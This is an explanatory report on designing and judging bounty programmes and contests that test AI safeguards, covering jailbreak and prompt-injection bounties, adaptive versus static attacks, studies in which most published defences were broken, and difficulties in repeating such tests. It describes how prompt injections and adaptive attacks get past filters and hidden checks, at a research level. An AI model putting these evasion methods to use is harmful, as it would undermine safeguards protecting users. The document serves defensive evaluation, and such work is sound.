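Those figures assume that the analyst is certain to win. An expert with a one-in-five chance would break even after 16 hours on a $10,000 prize, 56 hours on Anthropic's current $35,000 offer and 80 hours on OpenAI's $50,000 one. US prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so the equivalent rate today is $250 an hour, which halves all these break-even times.

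Another way to assess a reward is to divide it by the hours participants spent. In Anthropic's first bounty for its classifiers, participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours. If the company had paid a single $15,000 prize, they would have earned an average of $5 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage. Its public challenge in February 2025 paid $55,000 for an estimated 3,700 hours, or about $15 an hour.

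These averages include many hours from people with little chance of winning, so they don't show what a strong attacker could expect to earn. Contests can also offer rewards other than money. Microsoft invited its winning teams to help present the contest at an academic conference, and Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* in spring 2025 gave its ten best attackers a fast track to job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. Low pay therefore doesn't prove that good attackers stayed away, but it removes one reason to assume that they took part, so the organiser has to use the entrants' records to show that they were skilled.

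### Software bounties and safeguard bounties

The largest rewards that AI companies advertise are in software bounties, which pay for ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' accounts. Safeguard bounties instead pay for getting a model or agent to misbehave. When OpenAI launched its software bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety problems because, in words TechTarget quoted, they "are not individual, discrete bugs" that engineers could simply fix.

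OpenAI has since added two programmes for such problems. In July 2026 it turned its bounty for biological-risk jailbreaks into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The public safety bounty it announced in March covers prompt injections that hijack an agent at least half the time and other kinds of misuse, but not jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). Quinn, of the technology site Digit, put its top reward at $7,500. Pogorelec (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had raised its top reward for software flaws to $172,000 with bonuses.

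| Programme | What it pays for | Money on offer | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safeguards | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Up to $35,000 each | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents and other misuse | Up to $7,500 | The public |
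| OpenAI, software | Ordinary security flaws | Up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | The public |
| Gray Swan, 2025 contest | Attacks on AI agents, and false refusals | $171,800 in total | Anyone who registers |

Anthropic also keeps its programmes separate, and the rules for its software bounty on the HackerOne platform exclude jailbreaks. A judge who hears that a developer pays six-figure bounties should ask what they are for, because a large reward for software flaws doesn't show how hard the model is to jailbreak.

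### Open or invited entry

Open entry brings in people a recruiter would probably overlook. Kahn reports that the best attacker on Gray Swan's original platform, whose community grew to about 15,000 people, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Open entry also makes the test more credible to outsiders, because the developer can't exclude its toughest critics.

An organiser who invites attackers can check their skills, answer them promptly and share dangerous questions with them. Anthropic said it kept its May 2025 bounty invite-only so that it could answer participants promptly. Gray Swan also uses vetted attackers under secrecy agreements for its private contests, some of which involve models without safeguards. Inviting people may matter more as the work becomes harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling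 a chatbot, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it.

Open entry is the better test of a claim about ordinary users. To test a claim about experts, the organiser should hire some and pay them by the hour whether or not they succeed, which deals with Schneier's complaint about incentives. In 2005 he called bounties a reasonable addition to a company's own testers but no substitute for them. An organiser can use both methods, first paying experts to attack the system and then opening it to everyone.

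### Black-box or inside access

With *black-box* access, attackers see only what they send and what the system returns. This suits a claim about customers who use the finished product. Inside access may include the design of the safeguards, the scores that a classifier gives each message or the model itself. This access helps attackers find weaknesses faster, so it makes better use of a short test and a small budget. It also prepares the developer for a leak of the design.

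A test should give attackers at least as much access and help as the adversary in the claim would have. Giving them more makes a failed attack stronger evidence for the claim, but if they succeed, the organiser should check whether they needed the extra access or help before concluding that real attackers could do the same.

Contest rules can also deny entrants advantages that real attackers have. Gray Swan's 2025 contest concealed which models people were attacking and could disqualify anyone who tried to identify them. This kept entrants from favouring or sparing a particular company, but a real attacker usually knows which product is the target. The contest also banned automated tools, so people had to write every attack by hand. Such a ban makes a contest fairer but less realistic, because a criminal can have a program try thousands of variations overnight. An organiser who needs the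 ban for the competition can run a separate round without it.

### Account bans during testing

Developers may suspend people who repeatedly ask for forbidden things. If a contest enforces such bans, attackers may lose access just as they begin to learn how the system responds. If it doesn't, they can make hundreds of failed attempts, over which a real attacker would have lost many accounts.

Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a copy of the latest model and classifiers in public use, for authorised red teaming only. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if one prompt got answers to all five test questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation.

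The most informative arrangement is to suspend bans for the test but record each point at which the developer would normally have closed the account. The organiser can then publish two results, one for the safeguards alone and one for the safeguards with bans. If an attacker finds a jailbreak after 400 messages and would have lost an account every 50 messages, only the second result would show that a real attacker would need about eight accounts.

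### Secrecy agreements

Participants in Anthropic's safeguard bounty may tell others that the programme exists and that they are taking part. They need the company's consent to reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards, or any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for the GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

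Nondisclosure terms keep working jailbreaks out of circulation and protect the test questions, which might point people toward dangerous information. But outsiders then can't tell whether nobody won the bounty or the winners aren't allowed to talk about it.

Anthropic's rules for software flaws are more generous. In them, the company says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Gray Swan's 2025 contest let participants share their attacks 30 days after it ended. A safeguard bounty could use a similar delay, with an exception for details that would still be dangerous. Even if the attacks must stay secret, the organiser can publish how many people took part, how long they spent and how many succeeded. An agreement should leave participants free to confirm or dispute those figures.

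### Legal protection for researchers

Many software bounties include a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) contains one but does not cover red teaming of the company's models. The public terms of Anthropic's safeguard bounty authorise red teaming but do not include a safe harbour, though the agreement participants sign may. In 2024 OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model behaviour, but generally did not pay for that research.

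Contest platforms' legal terms also vary. On its *Security* page, Gray Swan promises not to sue people who report flaws in its own products. In its published general contest terms, it denies any liability to entrants and gives itself and its partners a permanent licence to use whatever entrants submit.

Researchers also need to keep their access to the system they are studying. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer both a legal and a technical safe harbour. The technical one would be a promise not to suspend people's accounts for good-faith safety research. Without that promise, independent researchers can lose access even if nobody threatens to sue them.

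Felten's case suggests that the promise should list the permitted activities and cover publication as well as testing, since the music industry objected to the paper. It should also bind everyone with a stake in the system. A developer can't waive the rights of another company whose software its agent uses, and OpenAI's safety bounty requires participants to respect such companies' terms. The organiser should therefore get those companies' permission before the test or replace their services with simulations. Anthropic's safe harbour applies only if Anthropic decides that the researcher acted in good faith. Researchers would have more reason to rely on it if an outside arbiter made that decision.

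### Paying per winner or per finding

A prize for only the first person to succeed is cheap and easy to explain, but it discourages people who expect strong rivals. In its GPT-5.5 bounty, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person with a full universal jailbreak. If ten equally good experts compete for such a prize and one of them is sure to win, each can expect to earn $2,500 on average. At $125 an hour, this pays for 20 hours of work. Microsoft divided $10,000 in prize money among the top four teams, with $4,000 for the best and $1,000 for the fourth.

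Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, and pays more when the answers are more detailed and accurate. Other experts therefore have a reason to continue after one has succeeded. The organiser of such a scheme needs a clear test of what counts as new, or people will submit small variations of one attack.

Gray Swan's 2025 contest combined several methods:

| Share of the prize money | Paid for |
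|---|---|
| $86,000 | High places on the rankings by number of breaks |
| $45,000 | Every valid break, in equal shares |
| $25,800 | Being first to achieve all of a round's target behaviours on one model |
| $10,000 | Reports of false refusals |
| $5,000 | A newcomer's first successful break |

A second success by the same person on the same model and task earned nothing in the rankings, so people had to look for different failures. The equal shares could become very small. In the organisers' example, 3,000 breaks in the first two rounds would earn $5 each. Equal shares reward finding many easy failures, while the $300 bonuses for a full set on one model reward persistence.

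To support a claim that a system is hard to break, an organiser should put most of the money on the failure named in the claim and pay smaller amounts for partial successes. The smaller payments encourage attackers to report near misses, which FEAL's contest could not record. To compare several models or map their weaknesses, it makes more sense to spread the money over many distinct findings. Paying for false refusals, as Gray Swan did, is worthwhile in either case because it gives attackers a reason to report a system that resists attack by refusing too much.

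## Defences that passed their first tests and then fell

Even skilled, well-paid attackers can produce weak evidence that a defence works if they only repeat attacks that worked on other systems. Suppose a school collects 200 tricks that pupils have used to get essays from other AI homework tutors, and trains its own tutor to refuse them. The tutor refuses all 200, and the school reports an attack success rate of zero. A pupil who spends an evening changing the request after each refusal may still get an essay.

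The school ran a *static test*, which uses a fixed set of attacks that do not change in response to the defence. The pupil made an *adaptive attack*, which is designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines adaptive attacks more strictly. The attacker starts after the developer has finished the defence, uses knowledge of how it works, and is limited only by the *threat model*, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can see and do, and what resources they have. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker has to take the new version into account.

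A weak defence can pass any static test if it happens to fit the attacks in that test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) state an informal rule that for any attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. For example, a school could pass its own test by banning the 200 phrases the test uses.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. When they counted only the attacker's first message, 0 to 1 percent of the attacks succeeded. With the same scenarios, models and scoring, 8.3 to 19.0 percent succeeded when the attacker had 15 rounds and could react to earlier replies. Some of that increase must come from having more tries, but a real attacker would usually have more tries too.

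### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

The longest published record concerns image-recognition programs. One may correctly label a photo of a cat, then call it a lorry after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. Many teams proposed defences, and three studies later retested them.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting altered images, taken from the first seven papers to propose such methods. They tested each one against up to three kinds of attacker: one who didn't know about the detector, one who knew how it worked but had no copy, and one who knew everything about it. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. Against the fully informed attacker,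 five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only with simple images.

On pictures of handwritten digits, two of these detectors caught about 98 percent of the altered images when the attacker ignored them. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade the detectors, every attack succeeded, and the changes to the pictures were only about 10 percent larger.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods worked even against attackers with full inside access. Such attackers usually rely on the *gradient*, a calculation of how small changes to the picture would affect the classifier's error. They use it to alter the picture step by step in ways that increase the error.

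Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless to attackers, sometimes without their designers intending it. Pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, but attacks that followed the gradient couldn't find them, so the designers concluded that there were none. Athalye and colleagues found them by other means, beating six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

One team could have found the flaw in its test from its own results. Its classifier labelled 80 percent of pictures correctly when the attacker had access to the model's internals, but only 67 percent when the attacker had prepared the pictures on a different model. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well as one who knows less, so the first attack must have been faulty. A better attack with the same access reduced accuracy to 30 percent. Another team had dismissed a stronger attack on its classifier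 as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out and cut that classifier's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

They also recommend running the attack with no limit on how much the attacker may change the picture. The attack should then always succeed, since the attacker could replace the cat with a lorry. If it doesn't, the attack needs fixing before anyone draws conclusions about the defence. This is a positive control. The equivalent for a language model is running the same attacks with the safeguards switched off.

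According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and weakened every one, although almost all had come with adaptive tests. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Others had built attacks so complicated that they failed for reasons unrelated to the defence.

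| Study | Defences | Typical earlier test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | Attacks that ignored the detector | All 10 evaded |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | Attacks that relied on the gradient | 6 beaten fully, 1 partly, 2 held |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | Adaptive attacks of poor quality | All 13 weakened, some to zero |

The defences weakened to very different degrees. One dropped from 50 percent accuracy under attack to 0.16 percent. Another, which Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected to survive, dropped from 55 to 37 percent. They contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing. One team did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

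The word "adaptive" in a test report is therefore not enough. A judge should ask what the attackers changed to suit this defence, what else they tried, and why they stopped. Running an automated attack tool isn't enough either. The best one available in 2020 was run on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

### InstaHide's open challenge

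Researchers can also invite others to break a defence, as the designers of a privacy method did in 2020. *InstaHide* (2020) describes a way for organisations such as hospitals to train a model on private images without revealing them. The method blends each private image with several others, then randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. The result looks like noise to a person.

In *InstaHide Challenge*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) published 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones and invited anyone to recover the originals. They explained how they would score entries and asked for each attack's code and running time. *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020) reports that a team including Carlini solved the challenge the week after its release.

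One of the team's two solutions exploited a programming mistake and needed about $4 of computing. The other defeated InstaHide itself for less than $20. On their leaderboard, the organisers list similar running times and note that the programming mistake is not fundamental to the method. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020), the team also proved limits on what any method of this general kind could achieve under a stricter definition of privacy.

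The InstaHide challenge was a well-designed contest because attackers knew the method, anyone could enter, and the organisers could check a solution against the original images. But Carlini objects that the InstaHide paper never defined the privacy it claimed, so nobody could prove the claim wrong during the four months before the challenge appeared.

After the attack, the designers said they had never intended InstaHide for "mission-critical" encryption. They also pointed out that the challenge had released 50 encoded versions of each private image, more than some uses would require. Carlini, who had a stake in the dispute, called this moving the goalposts, and later corrected the post to say that the designers had told the prize committee about the attack before InstaHide won.

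The limits that the designers described may have been reasonable, but readers needed to know them before the contest. Even a real limit can be temporary. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* reports that a modified InstaHide easily defeats the first attack, then presents a new attack that breaks the modified version. An organiser who thinks a method is safe only for certain uses should state those uses in the rules and test them.

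### A claim that survived

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), a group at MIT, developed one of the two defences that held in 2018. They used *adversarial training*, in which a classifier learns from altered pictures as well as ordinary ones. At each stage of training, a strong attack produced new altered pictures against the current classifier, so the attack adapted as the classifier changed.

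The group claimed resistance to a "first-order adversary", meaning an attacker who relies on gradients. It also limited how far the attacker could change each pixel, to about 3 percent of the full brightness range for small colour photographs.

The group then ran open challenges on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs. It published the training code and the design of each network but withheld the *weights*, the numbers the network learns in training. According to *MNIST Challenge* (2017), the organisers planned to accept attacks on the digit classifier for two months. They extended the deadline to 15 October 2017 and released the weights four days later. The classifier still labelled about 93 percent of the pictures correctly against the best two attacks from that round. *CIFAR10 Challenge* (2017) gives 10 December as the release date for the photograph classifier's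 weights. Both challenges then continued with a separate leaderboard for attackers who had the weights.

Because the two rounds were separate, readers could see how the classifiers performed against outsiders and then against people who knew everything about them. A language model developer could do something similar by first offering access through a chat window and later giving vetted attackers details of the safeguards.

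When Athalye and colleagues attacked the photograph classifier with full access, it labelled 47 percent of the altered pictures correctly. They concluded that their attacks had not invalidated the group's claims. AutoAttack, a set of automated attacks from 2020, later reduced the figure to about 44 percent, but the classifier still resisted attacks far better than one without adversarial training.

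The MIT group had specified the attacker and the size of the changes, tested with strong attacks, and published everything others needed to disprove its claims. InstaHide's designers also published their method but had not defined success in advance. Most of the designers whose defences were broken in 2018 had stated clear claims but tested them with attacks that didn't work properly.

It also helped that the MIT group did not claim too much. The other defence that held in 2018 had claimed only 16 percent accuracy under attack, with smaller changes to the pictures, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15 percent. The claim was accurate even though the defence was weak. Similarly, a classifier that gets more than half of the altered pictures wrong is unreliable even if its designers predicted this correctly.

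Adversarial training has since improved. The best accuracy under attack on the same kind of photographs is 71.1 percent, according to CodeSOTA's leaderboard page *Adversarial Robustness*. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the approach as still robust in tests but lists serious drawbacks: it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, becomes harder to use as models grow, and gives little protection against kinds of alteration the model was not trained on.

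### Twelve language-model defences

Researchers who moved on to language models often went back to static tests. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, found that researchers had tested most new defences against either a fixed list of old attacks or generic automated attacks with a small budget. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released the study in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

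"The Attacker Moves Second" tested twelve defences of four types. Some add instructions that tell the model to stick to the user's task. Others train the model on known attacks, put a separate filter around it, or run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the attacks were adapted to each defence, the rate was above 90 percent for most of them.

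MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time in a simulated office, using a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised that rate to 96 percent in the same simulated office. Data Sentinel uses a hidden check to detect attacks, and its designers had reported that it missed almost none. An automated attacker that learned from its failures got past it in every case.

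For seven of the defences, the team also compared static and adaptive attacks on the same models. The table gives attack success rates for two of these defences and the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed when it was not under attack.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
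|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (instructions) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (instructions) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
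| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

Static attacks never worked against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 75 percent of cases. A developer could have added a useless filter to this model, run the static test and credited the filter with a perfect score. A fragile system can pass the static test as easily as a sound one, so a pass is not evidence that a system is sound.

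PIGuard gave Gemini the most protection, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74 to 39 percent. A less intrusive version might have stopped fewer attacks.

The defences did make attacks a little harder. The automated attacker could make up to 800 tries in each case. When it succeeded against Gemini, it typically needed 13 tries with no added defence and 46 with PIGuard, but a program can still make 46 tries quickly and cheaply.

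### A contest for human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes. It had more than 500 entrants and 40 challenges, covering ten models and five defences. Entrants wrote text for an agent to read and watched how it responded. A program checked at once whether the attack had worked, and entrants could appeal the result to human judges. Entrants weren't told which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

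The top scorer won $8,000. Each challenge also had a $200 prize for the shortest successful attack, and anyone could take that prize by finding a shorter one.

Together, the human entrants beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that the automated attacker also tried, at least one person succeeded each time, while the program succeeded on 69 percent. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them beat 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program.

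Most submissions failed. Against MELON, for example, no more than 2.4 percent of the submissions worked on any of the six models tested. The perfect score shows that a large group can find some way in even though a typical attempt seldom succeeds. It matters more than the low success rate if attackers can share what they find.

The contest had a good control, since each challenge with a defence had a counterpart without one. One odd result was that attacks on one model succeeded in 43.7 percent of submissions with Spotlighting and only 28.8 percent without it. Entrants chose which challenges to try, and the prize for short attacks encouraged them to submit variations of an attack that already worked. This is a simpler explanation for the gap than Spotlighting making the model easier to hijack, though that is also possible. To measure a defence's effect, an organiser should assign entrants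 at random and count only each person's first success.

### Will every defence fall?

The three image studies and Nasr and colleagues together tested 44 defences and beat or weakened 42. These results do not prove that every defence will fall to a determined attacker.

The researchers don't seem to have picked easy targets. Carlini and Wagner took the first papers on their subject, and Athalye and colleagues took every paper from one conference that met their criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and reported on all of them. Nasr and colleagues chose well-known defences of several types, which leaves more room for judgement.

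Both studies left out defences that matter when judging how often attacks succeed. The 2018 study excluded two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only to resist attackers without inside access. The 2025 study excluded systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Researchers may also find it easier to publish a successful attack than a failed one, so the published record probably overstates how often attacks succeed.

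Most of the 44 defences were also research designs that were not updated in response to attacks. A company can watch for attacks and change its defence afterwards, as Anthropic has done with its classifiers. The record therefore supports a narrower prediction about new defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist attacks and have passed only their designers' tests. They will probably do much worse against a capable attacker who adapts to them.

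How much worse a defence performs than its first tests suggested depends on the threat model. Attackers of image models usually had full access to the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and sometimes let them see a filter's confidence scores. They tested whether a defence could be beaten and did not try to measure how hard that was. A job candidate who hides instructions in a CV may get only one try and never see the AI's response, so a 90 percent success rate in the study doesn't mean that nine in ten such candidates would succeed.

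Secrecy alone gives limited protection. Carlini and Wagner also evaded the detectors without copies of them. MELON's hidden check failed against 76 percent of attacks on one model even when the attacker knew nothing about the check, and against 95 percent when the attacker knew its design.

The number of attempts an attacker makes can matter as much as what the attacker knows about the defence. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. Prompt injections succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. Newer models show the same pattern. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 percent of attacks when the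 attacker could make 150 queries but only 66 percent at the largest query budget. A developer who quotes either figure should also state the query budget.

### Defences that limit what an agent can do

Some defences against prompt injection assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. They put an ordinary program between the model and the outside world that allows only certain actions. The school could let its tutor send email only to addresses on a list the staff control. If a hidden instruction led the tutor to send a pupil's work to a stranger, the program would block the message.

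CaMeL is a well-known example of a system whose security rests on its design, so attackers can't defeat it just by finding more persuasive words. Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which an agent with CaMeL completed 77 percent of its tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL's designers also showed that some information could still leak indirectly.

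Narisetty and colleagues warn that most published results for such systems come from static tests, as did those for the defences that later failed. They therefore tried an adaptive attack on one system, Progent, which checks each action against a set of rules. Progent reduced the success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. The adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time.

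That is encouraging but weak evidence. The test used a small, fairly weak model and a single handwritten attack template, and the researchers say it does not settle the question. The adaptive attack also did worse than the standard ones. A capable adaptive attacker could always fall back on the standard attacks, so this attack was probably not strong.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test, in which an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, adapting over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

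Such guarantees cover only what the rules can express. A program can recognise a known password but not a dangerous chemistry answer, so this approach protects much less against jailbreaks. The system also has to separate trusted from untrusted material. If a user pastes a hostile document into a request, the program may treat it as the user's own words. And an agent can't plan all its actions in advance if it has to read an email to find out what to do. Nasr and colleagues note that systems built this way suit only some tasks and are noticeably less useful as a result.

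A developer who makes such a claim should publish the rules, the reasoning behind them and the test results. Outsiders can then look for mistakes in the design, as Dijkstra advised for the multiplying machine. Attackers should also try to do harm through actions the rules allow. The school's tutor may be unable to write to strangers, but a hidden instruction could still make it send a teacher a false report about a pupil.

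## Making the result repeatable by others

Researchers who attacked image classifiers between 2017 and 2020 usually had copies of the systems and could run each attack as often as they liked. People who attack a hosted language model don't have a copy, and the developer can change the model at any time, so anyone who tries to check the result a month later may be testing a different model.

### Three ways to check a result

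Suppose a pupil reports that a certain request gets the homework tutor to write an essay. A teacher could send the tutor the same request, ask other pupils to find requests of their own, or search a month of homework logs for essays the tutor has written. People call all three "reproducing" the result. Official definitions don't help much, because the Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in 2020.

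| Check | What it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same attack on the same system | The exact attack, version, settings and grading rule | The reported result was not a recording or scoring mistake |
| Repeat the test with new attackers | The rules and tasks, a comparable system, and people at least as skilled | The result did not depend on who happened to take part |
| Reach the same conclusion by another method | A clear claim and a different source of evidence | The conclusion did not depend on a flaw in one test |

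The natural way to check a reported break is to rerun the attack. When a demonstration finds no break, rerunning the same attacks adds little because most of them will fail again, so someone who doubts the result needs new attackers.

Repeating a demonstration with different attackers can change the result considerably. Gray Swan's prompt injection contest had 464 participants, but Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled ones had a disproportionate influence on the results. If those few had not taken part, every model might have looked safer.

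The FAR.AI leaderboard is a partial example of using two methods. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 jailbreaks that a program assembled at random from known techniques and 500 that one experienced red teamer designed. The random set included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert's set included 385 and 231. Neither set included any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This agreement makes the ranking more credible, but both sets relied on the same techniques and graders, so both could miss the same jailbreaks. Evidence from ordinary use would be more independent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with adversarial audits and monitoring of models in training and in use.

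### Why language models are harder to retest

Machine learning had trouble with repeatability before chatbots. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods in 255 papers from 1984 to 2017, working from the text and ignoring any released code. Raff succeeded with 162, or 63.5 percent. The other 93 papers weren't necessarily wrong, since a description may have been unclear or Raff may have misread it.

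Many researchers want authors to publish their code, which makes experiments much easier to rerun. Raff considers this important but insufficient. Rerunning the code also repeats any mistakes in it, whereas rebuilding the method from its description might expose them.

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. Carlini and Tramèr had also worked on the image classifier retests. Their first reason is that attacks and their success are harder to define. An attack on an image classifier succeeded if the label was wrong, and the rules limited how far the attacker could change each pixel. With a language model, people have to judge whether an answer is harmful, and attackers may write almost anything. There is no agreed rule, for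 example, on whether it counts as a jailbreak when a model repeats a harmful sentence that the user typed and asked it to repeat.

Rando and colleagues also think the problems have become harder to solve. Gradient-based attacks work much less well on text than on images, and they wrote that people still found better attacks than programs did. Defenders therefore lacked a strong automatic attack to run against each new version. This point is slightly weaker now, because the program in Nasr and colleagues' study outperformed two of the three people who attempted every scenario, though not the entrants as a group.

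Rando and colleagues' third complaint is about evaluation. Researchers often use a language model to decide whether an attack worked, and it may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the content is harmless. Developers also update closed models without announcing it. Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work could produce little real progress.

They acknowledge other views. Some researchers think the problems look messier because the field now studies real systems instead of toy ones. Others say jailbreaks should be conceptually simpler than altered pictures, because the developer only has to prevent certain behaviour, whatever the context, while a classifier has to label every picture correctly. A third group thinks defences that usually work may be good enough.

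The complaint about evaluation is the most serious one for someone running a public demonstration, because no outsider can stop a developer from changing the system after the test. An organiser can fix much of the definition problem by stating the attacker, the harm and the threshold in advance. A claim that a system is hard to break also doesn't require a perfect defence.

### Models that change or get swapped

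FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and Grok 4.5 two weeks later. Its expert's set included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, it included about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. Two people who tested "Grok" that summer could therefore have reported contradictory results for biology and both been right.

The usual way to make a test repeatable is for the developer to offer a fixed version of the model with a dated name, and for testers to record that name. This works only until the developer retires the version, and the filters around a model can change while the model stays the same. A developer that relies on a public challenge could promise to keep the whole tested system, including its filters, available to outside evaluators for, say, two years. Models with openly available weights avoid most of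 these problems because anyone can keep a copy.

Once a developer has fixed a jailbreak, rerunning the attack will fail, so outsiders can't tell whether the original report was true. The tester can prevent this problem by having a third party rerun the attack before telling the developer, provided that this takes hours rather than weeks.

A service may also answer with a different model from the one it names. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a company selling access to a model can save money by substituting a smaller one or a *quantised* copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. It may also redirect requests to another model when its servers are busy. The customer sees only text, and the substitute may have different safety behaviour.

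Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably show which model is running. The models that Cai and colleagues tested could often name their family and developer, but they gave correct technical details less than 5 percent of the time. A hidden instruction could also make them claim to come from another company. Earlier researchers trained classifiers that told different models apart by their writing about 98 percent of the time. But when Cai and colleagues trained such classifiers to distinguish each of four models from quantised copies of itself, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

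*API-TAIL* (2026) reports better results from text alone. On 26 honest services offering two open models, its test raised false alarms at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a provider swapped one answer in ten, the detection rate was at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 settings. If 10 out of 100 providers cheated this way, a test with exactly those rates would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 6 honest ones, so an alarm would be a reason to investigate but not proof of cheating.

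Such tests usually need a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of an open model, but only the developer and its partners can run one of Claude or GPT. An outsider testing those models can at most notice that today's answers differ from last month's.

### Answers that vary by chance

A language model usually chooses each next word partly at random, so the same jailbreak can work once and fail the next time although nothing has changed. If a jailbreak works 30 percent of the time, a single rerun has a 70 percent chance of failing, but the chance that ten reruns all fail is less than 3 percent.

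Testers can make a model's answers vary less by lowering a setting called temperature, if the service lets them. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that gave customers only partial control over such settings. Lowering the temperature also makes the test less like ordinary use, where answers vary more.

It is usually better to run each attack many times and report a range with the rate. The table shows 95 percent intervals for two invented tests and for FAR.AI's random search, all calculated with Wilson's formula, which FAR.AI also uses.

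| Result | Measured rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 successes in 20 runs | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 60 successes in 200 runs | 30% | 24% to 37% |
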